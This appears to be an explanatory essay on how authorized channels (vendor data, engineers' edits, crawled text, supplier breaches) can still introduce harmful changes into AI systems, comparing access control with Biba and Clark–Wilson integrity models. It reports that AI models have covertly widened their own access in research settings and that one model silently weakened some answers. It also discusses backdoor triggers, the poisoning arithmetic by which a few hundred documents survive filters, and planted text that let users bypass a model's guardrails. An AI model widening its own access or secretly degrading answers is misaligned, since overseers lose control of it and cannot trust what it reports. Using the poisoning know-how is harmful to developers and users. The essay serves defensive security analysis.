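# Harmful changes to AI systems made through authorized channels

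## How AI systems are changed, and what access control checks

An approved change is a change to an AI system's data, weights, prompts or code, made through the proper procedure by someone entitled to make it. It is a harmful approved change if its approvers would have refused it had they known its effects. For example, a contractor may deliver a flawed batch of training data on schedule, or an engineer may ship a routine update that makes the system worse in ways nobody foresaw. Some harmful approved changes are deliberate and others are mistakes.

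The usual protection against unwanted changes is access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine which person or program may perform which action on which resource. How much it covers depends on how a model is made and how many people and suppliers contribute to it.

### From web pages to a released model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from code written by a programmer. Anyone who supplies the training material or decides how the model is trained therefore changes the model.

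Apertus, a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a useful example because its developers publish the data and training recipe along with the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the current version, which has an 8-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model.

Version 1.0 of the Apertus model learned language in 2025 through pretraining, the first training on very large text collections, which used 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, the team continued pretraining the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio. The team used only public datasets, so other people had already done the crawling and much of the filtering. A single collection of educational web pages from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, made up 47.5 per cent of the text in the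 first two stages. A new text source also had to pass a review of its licence and provenance (the record of where data, code or weights came from and what people did to them) and raise benchmark scores in a small trial run. For images and audio, the team mostly relied on the publishers' filtering, which missed some errors. Captions in one image collection still contained parts of the instructions given to the AI model that wrote the captions, and Apertus occasionally repeated those instructions.

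Engineers choose the data mixture and the training settings, and their errors reach the weights just as directly. Xu and colleagues discarded their first run of the smaller model's opening stage because of their own errors. The corpus was spread across personal directories with no master list, so the launch scripts found only part of it, and the model trained without its high-quality English web pages, mathematics and code. The team had also doubled the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. The model got worse at handling text, and its scores did not recover.

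Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, began with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Here the purpose was to turn a text predictor into an assistant. The text part of the dataset held 3,707,851 examples from 32 sources, and other AI models wrote much of it. For instance, models from Google, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax produced worked solutions to mathematics problems. The team found some harmful answers to dangerous requests, and refusals of harmless ones, in a safety dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, so it had an OpenAI model rewrite the answers and an Alibaba model check them.

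In the next stages, the model trained on its own output. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, such as code that ran correctly on test cases. Then the smaller model generated 12 answers to each prompt, an Alibaba model scored them for helpfulness, and training pushed the Apertus model towards the best answer and away from the worst. Other developers give some of that scoring to annotators, who are paid to write, rank or label examples. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the think tank IAPS, names the annotation company Scale AI as an example of an outside source whose data need closer scrutiny.

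The team's final release is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, together with the settings needed to run it. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, 15 outside organizations tried out both models. One of them found that the larger model kept generating text after it had finished a request to a software tool, and made up the tool's reply. A faulty text-generation setting caused the error, and the team corrected it.

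After release, anyone who accepts the terms may download Apertus, fine-tune it on their own data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes each conversation. Companies that run their own models as a service can make similar changes at any time. When Anthropic found that a new Claude model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai service, and left changes to the weights for future releases.

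A commercial model may have more suppliers, and outsiders know less about them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, licensed collections and private datasets from third parties. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, data from employees' use of internal models, printed texts, and material generated by other AI models. It names none of the private suppliers. Developers who publish their models' weights often disclose no more. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) covers 27 open-weight entries, of which five documented how the developer acquired the pretraining data.

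### One upload and the controls it passes

Suppose a developer buys fine-tuning data from a vendor, and the vendor uses valid credentials to upload 52,000 training examples. A batch of this size is ordinary. For example, Xu and colleagues took 52,727 examples of tool use from an open dataset by Glaive AI, and these made up 1.4 per cent of their text examples.

Authentication checks who is making a request. The vendor's upload program presents a credential, such as a password or a secret key, and the developer's server compares it with the record for that account. A match shows that the sender holds the credential the developer issued to the vendor, but not who is using it, so a thief with the same credential would pass.

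Authorization determines whether an account may perform an action on a resource. When a vendor tries to upload a file to a folder, the server checks a list of permissions and allows the upload if an entry lets that vendor add files to that folder. It checks nothing about the file itself, except perhaps its size or format.

One principle for drawing up that list is least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its work requires. The vendor can add files to its own folder but cannot read another vendor's data, overwrite an approved dataset or start a training run. This ensures only that the vendor's batch goes into the vendor's folder. The developer cannot narrow the vendor's access much further, because the vendor's job is to deliver examples that will change the model.

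When someone uploads a batch of data, the log records the account, the time, and the file's name and size. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to make such logs tamper-proof and to record every later filter and transformation of the data, so that investigators can retrace what happened if a dataset is found to be compromised.

The vendor digitally signs the batch by first running it through a hash function, which produces a short number that changes if even one character of the file does. The vendor then signs that number with a private key, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the batch is identical to the one the key holder signed. The developer can later compute the hash again to confirm that nobody has altered the stored copy.

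If a few hundred of the 52,000 examples teach the model something wrong, through carelessness or by design, the credential still matches the account, the permission still covers the folder, the log entry is still accurate and the signature is still valid. The hash function processes every character of the batch, but only to confirm that the batch is unchanged. None of these controls assesses what a model would learn from the examples.

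Developers need checks other than access control to find out whether an authorized change is harmful. Xu and colleagues removed duplicate prompts and searched their fine-tuning data for overlap with 595 benchmarks. They also checked that the tool-use conversations were well formed, with valid arguments and a non-empty reply to each call, though a conversation that passes this check can still teach a model a bad habit.

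### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means people without permission cannot see or copy something, integrity means it stays authentic and uncorrupted, and availability means it works when people need it. A rival who copied the vendor's batch would breach its confidentiality. The Apertus team had an availability failure when automatic clean-up rules on its supercomputer deleted parts of the prepared corpus mid-project, though the team could regenerate them from its scripts.

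People use the word "integrity" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the batch has integrity if nobody has altered it since its approval, and hashes and signatures help to establish that. In the wide sense, it has integrity if it is fit for its purpose and free of corruption, which a signature cannot show. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Their definition goes beyond the narrow sense because it includes secret modifications, which an employee with full permissions can make. They rate attacks by such insiders as moderately likely.

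They worry most about changes made through training data. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the trained model acquires a behaviour its developer does not want. An outsider can try to poison pretraining data by publishing material on the open web, but poisoning post-training data usually requires inside access, such as a contracted vendor has.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular input. The model can still pass ordinary tests, because testers may never supply that input.

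The trigger is the input that sets off a backdoor. It may be a phrase, a meaningless string of characters or a recognizable situation, such as work on a government's software.

Banerjee and Aarne observe that work on AI security has concentrated on protecting weights from theft and has given integrity less attention. They say availability already gets enough care because companies lose revenue and customers during outages. For confidentiality, they cite *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) that draws on interviews with 32 experts to set out five levels of protection, but they know of no equivalent for integrity. In a shorter essay, Banerjee adds that a developer that protected its weights perfectly against theft would still have to worry about someone tampering with the model or its data.

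RAND's work gives Banerjee and Aarne some support. RAND confined its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and acknowledged integrity as important but outside its scope. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the same framework to research know-how and identified 44 ways an adversary could obtain it, so it too is about confidentiality. Two reports from one institution can't show what the whole field has studied, and Banerjee and Aarne themselves cite a number of experiments on poisoning. They find that developers lack a framework that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance.

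RAND chose weights partly because developers can put them behind interfaces that resist copying, whereas training data often come from public sources or commercial aggregators and are "less under the exclusive control of the AI organization". Bought data, such as the vendor's batch, fall into that category.

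## Why an authorized change can still be a harmful one

An approved change counts as harmful if whoever made it had the right to make it and followed the set procedure, but the approvers would have refused it had they known its effects. This definition does not depend on intent, because an engineer who plants a fault and an engineer who overlooks one can make the same change with the same permissions and sign-off.

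A change is harmful here if it is harmful by the approvers' own standards, meaning they would have refused it had they known its effects. Since nobody can observe that hypothetical refusal, the best evidence is usually what the approvers do once they find out. The Apertus engineers, for instance, were authorized to launch their flawed first run, and they discarded it once they saw the scores.

### What falls outside the definition

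An intruder has no right to make any change, so an intrusion falls outside the definition however much damage it does. So does the use of stolen credentials, although this is harder to notice. In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, and took credentials, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Uber says that an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). The permission belonged to Fireworks, not the attacker, so the access was unauthorized even though the credentials were genuine.

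Insider risk only partly overlaps with the definition. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes it as the misuse of authorized access in ways that could damage national security, government operations or the protection of sensitive information. This includes copying secret files, which doesn't change an AI system, but excludes a careful engineer's update that goes wrong, because the engineer hasn't misused any access. The paper extends the idea to AI models, which have covertly widened their own access in research settings. A model that did this to edit training code would be acting without authorization. If its developers had given it that access and it followed their procedure, the same edit could be a harmful approved change.

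A program can also misuse rights it really has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

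Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it "serves two masters". It had its own authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but no way to indicate which it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user who had none for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

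The user at Tymshare had no right to modify the billing file, and nobody had approved overwriting it. In a harmful approved change, an authorized person does exactly what the approvers meant to allow. For example, a vendor who uploads a flawed batch of training data to its own folder would hold a valid capability for that folder.

An honest mistake meets the definition if it went through the normal procedure, as the Apertus run did. It does not if someone skipped the review, or if the approvers knew about the fault and went ahead anyway. The definition also excludes open disagreement about policy. If a company knowingly decides that its model should refuse to discuss elections, critics may be right that the decision is bad, but the company would not have stopped the change if it had known more about it.

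### Authorized by whom

Whether a change is authorized depends on whose authorization is meant. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and runs a marketplace of extensions for it, had issued a key to Fireworks. David reports that this key opened a store of records from coding agents that still contained usable credentials. On 29 October 2026, an attacker used a credential from Cursor's exposed data to place malicious copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) puts the number of developers exposed at up to 5,000, over about eleven hours. The extension gathered information about the machine it ran on and tried to open a tunnel for remote access, according to *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire,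 2026).

Cursor called the copies "unauthorized", which was accurate on its side. But a developer who installed the extension that morning was allowed to install software and chose a well-known product from the usual marketplace. An employer that required approval for new tools might well have given it. The intrusion at the supplier therefore reached the customer as an approved change.

An attack can also pass through more intermediaries. Greig reports that in a second incident that month, attackers reached Fireworks's development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (August 2026) describes a breach of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models. The breach involved a poisoned security scanner, and the attackers needed no exploit against customers, who only had to install the package. In an older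 case, SolarWinds's signed software updates carried attackers' code to its customers.

### Hard cases

If a thief takes over a data vendor's account and uploads a poisoned batch of 52,000 examples, the upload is an intrusion because the thief had no right to make it, even though the developer's server records an ordinary delivery. If the thief instead alters the batch on the vendor's computers and the vendor's staff unknowingly upload it, the developer receives an authorized change. The two batches could be identical. Stronger authentication might keep out the thief who uses the account, but it would rightly allow the vendor's staff to upload the batch. Inspecting the examples would be equally likely to catch the poisoning in both cases.

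Text on a public website raises a different difficulty because its author never deals with the developer. Banerjee and Aarne cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Pliny could post in public repositories but had no right to change the model. DeepSeek's staff did have that right, and they changed the model by training it on the collected code. If they followed the company's procedure and would have dropped the text had they understood it, then an outsider caused a harmful approved change. The case somewhat resembles Hardy's compiler, since a crawler also uses its owner's authority to handle material from strangers. But a capability would not have helped, because a crawler that stores such text is writing where it should.

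At Elon Musk's company xAI, technical permissions allowed a change to the chatbot Grok that company procedure did not. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI, an employee had directed Grok at 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to give a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). The company called this an "unauthorized modification" and said that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). xAI promised measures to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that until then they could.

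That classification rests on xAI's own account. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who tried Grok before the fix, thought someone had deliberately set the answer and then made a mistake that made it come up far too often. If the people in charge of the prompt had approved such an instruction without expecting it to spread to questions about baseball, the change would meet the definition after all. Two months later, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a congressional task force asked what tests xAI had completed before updating Grok, whether the May update had followed a different process, and whether xAI planned any version for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

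It is less clear whether an earlier edit to Grok was authorized. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's published system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). If xAI required confirmation at the time, the employee broke procedure. Otherwise, the edit was authorized but still harmful, since xAI reversed it as soon as people pointed it out.

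The owner of a model may also want it biased. An owner who orders this openly has made a policy decision, because the approver knows the effect and intends it. If the order is secret, each party's approval has to be judged separately. The owner has approved the change knowingly, but if the company's rules also require a safety team to sign off on releases and the owner deceives that team, the team has approved something it would have refused. So has a customer who adopts the model believing it is neutral. An extreme example would be a secret loyalty, which is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organization.

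When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was only partly open about one of the model's restrictions. It disclosed in the 319-page system card, a document of safety information, that the model would, without telling the user, give weakened answers to some requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers and developers protested, it made the restriction visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that the launch announcement left out this restriction, although it listed three other kinds and promised to inform users whenever those applied.

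The essay also gives a possible justification for the silence. A visible refusal helps people trying to get around a safeguard, because it shows them whether an attempt has worked. But users cannot report a wrongly weakened answer if they do not know they have received one. Anthropic's approvers knew from the start that the model would hold back without notice, so for them this was a policy. Their reversal after the protests does not show that they had approved it in ignorance. It could still have been a harmful approved change for a research group that adopted Fable 5 based on the launch announcement but would have refused it after reading the system card.

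### "Secret or unauthorized modifications"

Banerjee and Aarne's definition of AI integrity, which rules out "secret or unauthorized modifications", sorts these cases differently.

| Case | Harmful approved change? | Secret or unauthorized? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads data through a vendor's account | No, the thief had no right | Yes, unauthorized |
| A vendor openly delivers a careless batch | Yes, if the developer would have refused it | No |
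| Apertus engineers train on an incomplete corpus | Yes | No |
| A crawler collects harmful public text | Yes, if staff followed procedure | Depends on how far "secret" stretches |
| An employee changes Grok's prompt, May 2025 | No, on xAI's account | Yes, unauthorized |
| An owner openly orders a biased model | No | No |
| An owner secretly orders a biased model | Yes, for approvers whom the owner deceives | Yes, secret |

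Banerjee and Aarne's definition leaves out changes that someone makes openly and with permission but that turn out badly. Broadening "secret" to cover any effect the approvers did not know about would apply the word even to a vendor who hid nothing and knew no more than the developer did. The omission fits the threats they list: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations, all of which act on purpose.

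Some of their other wording is broader. They want training data to be "high-quality and free from poisoning", and a carelessly prepared batch would fail that standard. Concentrating on attackers is reasonable in a report about national security. However, a developer with a suspicious batch often cannot tell at first whether the cause is sabotage or carelessness, and has to decide whether to train on the batch either way.

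### The argument in steps

The case against relying on access control alone has three premises:

1. An access-control system decides according to who is making a request, and what action they want to perform on which resource.
2. Whether a change does harm depends on its content and on what that content does to the system.
3. The requester's identity and the requested action do not determine the content or its effect.

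It follows that access control alone cannot exclude harmful changes while letting useful ones through.

Let an access decision be *f*(*s*, *a*, *r*), where *s* is the person or program making the request, *a* is the action, *r* is the resource, and *f* gives either "allow" or "deny". Suppose one vendor uploads two batches to the same folder, a harmless batch *c*₁ and a harmful batch *c*₂. Since *s*, *a* and *r* are the same both times and the content of the batches is not an input, any *f* gives the same answer for both. Allowing the uploads lets in *c*₂, but denying them also keeps out *c*₁, which leaves the developer with data it has bought and cannot use.

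The third premise has exceptions, because some permissions are narrow enough to determine the content of a change. An engineer who is only permitted to restore one checkpoint, which has already passed its tests, cannot introduce new weights. Permission to supply new training data cannot be that narrow, because a developer that could list every acceptable example in advance would have no reason to buy the data.

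A change's content may not be enough to show whether it is harmful. Banerjee and Aarne describe subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait by training on another model's apparently unrelated output, but only when both models come from the same base model. The same training file can therefore harm one model but not another.

### Objections

Recent breaches give a good deal of support to the case for access control. Fireworks lost its credentials before Cursor's marketplace served anything malicious. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that three more companies disclosed breaches in the same weeks, and that hackers were harvesting access tokens for AI services. If most incidents begin with an access failure, a developer with a limited budget may well be right to defend against deliberate attacks by first securing its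 accounts and pressing its suppliers to do the same.

These examples do not establish what share of harmful changes begins this way. Even a full count of recorded incidents would probably overrepresent break-ins, because a break-in leads to an investigation and customer notices, whereas the only sign of a poor batch of data may be a slightly worse model. Customers also cannot repair their suppliers' security. The developers who installed the malicious extension could have received it even with faultless access control of their own.

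Unlike content checks, least privilege doesn't require anyone to know what a harmful change looks like. Letting fewer people alter a dataset reduces the opportunities for sabotage and accidents, often with few drawbacks. David advises companies to limit what each vendor's key can access and from which networks, to send vendors as little data as possible, and to practise cutting a vendor off quickly. Giving Fireworks a key with narrower access, or keeping credentials out of agent records, might have prevented the attack on Cursor's marketplace.

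Banerjee and Aarne warn that many protective measures impose "productivity taxes". For example, they want developers to divide the work on data filters among separate teams so that no insider understands how all the filters work, but they accept that this may make the filters worse. Even with narrow permissions, a data vendor must be able to deliver examples, which means it can also deliver harmful ones.

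Another objection is that authorization rules can take account of content. A server could accept a batch only after a scanner has passed it, or refuse to deploy a model unless the request includes test results. Banerjee and Aarne propose something similar for deployment, where several people would have to authorize a new model and the logs would document what testing was done and how the model should behave. The objection is fair, because the first premise describes ordinary permission rules and not every rule a server could apply. But such a rule excludes only the harm that the scanner or the tests can detect. Confirming that a test was run and what the result was does not make a weak test better at detecting harm.

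Elaborate rules also cause problems. Hardy recalled that each time Tymshare added a clause to let programs open some category of file, it created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each time it added a restriction, it broke legitimate programs. The last version of the rule that Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Those conditions concerned which files a program could open, and it is much harder to write a condition about what 52,000 examples will teach a model.

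The remaining objection is that content checks may discard more good text than poisoned text, and Banerjee and Aarne's own arithmetic gives this some support. Anthropic researchers found that 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that the same amount would work on a model with 5 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens of training data. If a filter removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker needs a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens, for enough to survive. That is still only 0.00029 per cent of the training data. The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards good text. A filter that wrongly discarded 1 per cent of it would throw away about a trillion useful tokens to remove fewer than 300 million harmful ones.

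Bought data is easier to check. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a 52,000-example batch would produce about 520 false alarms, few enough for people to read. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that developers vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data, so there may be more left to find. But they report that some poisoned datasets have passed a screening model that had been told what the attack was. A developer might reasonably conclude that a particular content check is not worth running. It would then have to look for the harm in the trained model's behaviour or internals, or accept the risk, because the vendor's permissions would not show whether the batch was harmful.

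## Integrity rules from computer security, applied to a training pipeline

Ordinary permission rules don't depend on what a change contains. Since the 1970s, security researchers have tried to fill that gap in two main ways. One is to label every file with how trustworthy it is. The other is to let users change important data only through certified programs. Either might stop an authorized person from making a harmful change, but both were designed for files and ledgers, and only parts of them work for model weights.

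### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, devised the best-known system of labels. He developed it for the US Air Force, which wanted an operating system it could trust with classified data, and described it in the report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Existing military rules controlled who could read a secret. They did not suit something like a database of interstate transport routes, which anyone may read but hardly anyone should be able to change, because logistics programs would depend on it in a national emergency.

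In Biba's model, every file has an integrity level based on how much damage its sabotage could do, and every program has one based largely on how trustworthy its user is. Let *I*(*s*) be the level of a program *s* and *I*(*o*) the level of a file *o*. The strict version of the policy has two main rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*), so no program reads from a lower level.
- *s* may write to *o* only if *I*(*o*) ≤ *I*(*s*), so no program writes to a higher level.

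If a program *s* reads file *o*₁ and then writes to file *o*₂, the two rules together require *I*(*o*₂) ≤ *I*(*s*) ≤ *I*(*o*₁). The same holds for longer chains of programs and files, so low-level data cannot reach a high-level file by any route. Biba compared the threat that the write rule addresses to an attack with a knife, and the threat that the read rule addresses to poison in someone's food.

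A second version, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read any file but lowers the program's integrity level to that of the least trusted file it has read: *I*′(*s*) = min(*I*(*s*), *I*(*o*)). Biba admitted that this had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lose the right to write to files it needed and could recover only by starting again. In a further variant, the levels of files can fall too. Careless programs then reduce everything to the lowest level, and the policy reveals contamination without preventing it.

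### A training run under Biba's rules

Suppose a developer assigns integrity level 0 to web text, 1 to a contracted vendor's data and 2 to its own carefully checked files, and wants to release a model at level 2. Under the strict policy, a training run at level 2 cannot read web text, so it cannot do ordinary pretraining. A run at level 0 can read all the data, but it can only write a checkpoint at level 0.

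Under the low-water-mark policy, the run starts at level 2 and falls to 0 when it reads its first web page. Later fine-tuning on excellent data does not raise the level, because the fine-tuning run has to read the level-0 checkpoint. If the finished model writes training examples for another model, those examples and the other model are at level 0 too.

Every version of Apertus would therefore be at level 0, as would any other model whose pretraining included a web crawl. The label would be accurate in a sense, since nobody has vouched for all that text, but it would not help a developer choose between two checkpoints.

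Developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software, face a similar problem with the text an agent reads while it works. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) points out that treating everything on a screen as untrusted would preserve integrity but make the agent useless. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses the low-water-mark rule instead. The model may read untrusted text, but its output takes the trust level of its least trusted input. A separate monitor uses those levels to decide what the output may control. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the rule to an agent's stored memories. These systems limit what a model can do after it has read untrusted text. In training, the output is the model itself, so developers can only restrict how it is used.

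Finer labels would help somewhat. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) suggests labelling individual data items so that a user can admit only those that meet some standard. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) divides the training data into domains and aims to make each output depend only on the domains the user may access. The design is meant to protect confidentiality, but a similar design might also let a developer switch off everything a model had learned from one vendor.

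Biba acknowledged that the strict policy's protection depends on how well people assign integrity labels. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) suggests that data collected and labelled by a trusted party may not need expensive checks for poisoning. Skipping these checks saves money if the threat comes from untrusted parties, but a harmful approved change can also come from a trusted supplier's data.

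In his integrity model, Biba assumed that each program had already been shown to work properly. He left programs that are malicious "or, more likely, incorrect" to program verification, which means proving properties of the code. He also described a looser ring policy, under which a program may read anything but must itself check that what it reads is sound. Pretraining on filtered web text works roughly like this, so its safety depends on how well the text is filtered.

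### Clark and Wilson's rules for authorized users

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney proposed a different approach in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They were concerned above all with authorized users, and wanted to prevent anyone, whatever their permissions, from changing data in a way that lost or corrupted a company's assets or accounts. The paper prompted a three-day workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

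Constrained data items are the data the model protects, such as account balances. Everything else, including whatever a user has just typed in, is an unconstrained data item. Users can change constrained items only through a transformation procedure, which is a program that someone has certified for the purpose. An integrity verification procedure tests whether the constrained items are valid at a particular moment.

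Five certification rules cover what people must establish:

1. The verification procedures really do show that the data are valid.
2. Each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data.
3. Permissions respect separation of duties, so that the person who makes a change cannot be the one who certifies it.
4. Each transformation procedure logs enough for someone to reconstruct what it did.
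5. A transformation procedure that accepts unconstrained data must, for every possible input, either turn it into valid data or reject it.

The computer must enforce four rules. Only certified procedures may change constrained data. Each user may run only the procedures listed for that user, and only on the data listed with those procedures. The computer must authenticate every user. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change its list of permitted users and data, and that person may not run the procedure.

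Clark-Wilson's fifth certification rule gives untrusted data a way to become trusted, which Biba's strict policy lacks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) draws on both models. It lets a stored memory gain authority only if at least two independent parties support it.

### A ledger and a checkpoint

Suppose a small bank holds £800 in cash and owes £500 to Anna and £300 to Ben. Its books balance if the customers' accounts add up to the cash. When Anna transfers £100 to Ben, each account holds £400 and the total is still £800. A faulty program that credited Ben without debiting Anna would bring the total to £900, and the verification procedure would detect the mismatch.

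If the books balance at the start, and every certified procedure keeps balanced books balanced, then the books will still balance after any number of transactions using these procedures, whoever carries them out. An auditor can therefore certify a few procedures instead of inspecting every transaction.

Books can balance and still be wrong. If a clerk moves Anna's £100 into his own account, the total stays the same, which is one reason for separation of duties. A ledger also describes things outside the computer. *Commercial Security* explains, in its account of the Clark–Wilson model, that a company can check its records by counting its stock or its money.

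No such test exists for a checkpoint. A developer can confirm that the file has the right number of weights and that its hash matches the approved copy, but a harmful model can pass both checks. The developer wants to know whether the model's output is acceptable for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. "Acceptable" also has no exact definition, and no known formula can determine from a model's weights whether it is safe.

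*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) found that trained models give only probabilistic guarantees, which depend on the training data, and that few verification methods covered data preparation or training. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025), the security researcher Bruce Schneier listed how to test and measure integrity as a problem that still needs research.

The table applies each part of the Clark–Wilson model to the bank and to a developer that buys fine-tuning data.

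| Clark–Wilson element | Bank ledger | Model training |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained data item | A payment request typed in by a clerk | The vendor's batch as it arrives |
| Constrained data item | The account balances | The approved dataset and the checkpoint |
| Transformation procedure | The program that posts transfers | The data filter, the training run and the release script |
| Integrity verification procedure | Adding up the accounts and counting the cash | An evaluation, which tries a sample of inputs |
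| Certification of a procedure | An auditor confirms that every transfer keeps the books balanced | A reviewer confirms that the run uses the approved data and settings, but cannot confirm that the result will be safe |
| Permission | A clerk may post transfers between customers' accounts | An engineer may run fine-tuning on the approved dataset |
| Separation of duties | The clerk who posts a transfer does not certify the program | The engineer who trains the model does not approve its release |
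| Log | Entries from which an auditor can reconstruct each balance | Records of the data, code and settings behind each checkpoint |

The enforcement rules and the log apply well to a training pipeline. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how a model was made, requires an authenticated record of every transformation, so that a verifier can detect an unauthorized operator or a missing stage. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cautions that data provenance alone is not enough, because developers select and convert raw data before training on it. If the Apertus team had kept a verified list of the files each run should read, it might have noticed that its first run was missing much of the corpus. But the log would have recorded the doubled learning rate as an ordinary setting.

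The certification rules are difficult to meet. The first and second require a definition of valid data, and the fifth requires a filter that handles every possible batch correctly. A program can meet the fifth rule for file format by rejecting any example it cannot parse, but nobody can similarly certify that a filter correctly judges what the examples will teach a model.

A developer could use a passing evaluation score as a substitute for validity, but would have to test again after every fine-tuning run. The bank's programs guarantee that data that was valid before they run is still valid afterwards, whereas a model that passed before fine-tuning may fail afterwards.

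### A flaw that is missing from the source

Certification is difficult even for ordinary software, because the code a reviewer reads may not match the program that runs. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) with a C compiler that was itself written in C, so each version compiled the next. He altered the compiler so that when it compiled the login program, it added code to accept a password he knew. When it compiled its own source code, it inserted both alterations into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source, and later versions would still contain them, "with no trace in source anywhere".

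An employee trusted to install the official compiler could install one with a hidden flaw without breaking into anything. Colleagues who reviewed the compiler's clean source and rebuilt it using the installed version would unknowingly pass on the flaw.

Thompson actually wrote the compiler he described. In a message quoted by Garcia (2023) in *trusting trust code*, the programmer Russ Cox announced that he had published the code, with notes, after Thompson sent it to him. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrated the same problem with a software-building tool other than a compiler.

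According to Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, everyone in computer security "knows" that there is no defence. He was introducing a paper by David A. Wheeler that offered one. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, later gave a formal proof of the method, which builds on a suggestion that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. In the common case of a compiler that builds itself, it works as follows:

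1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

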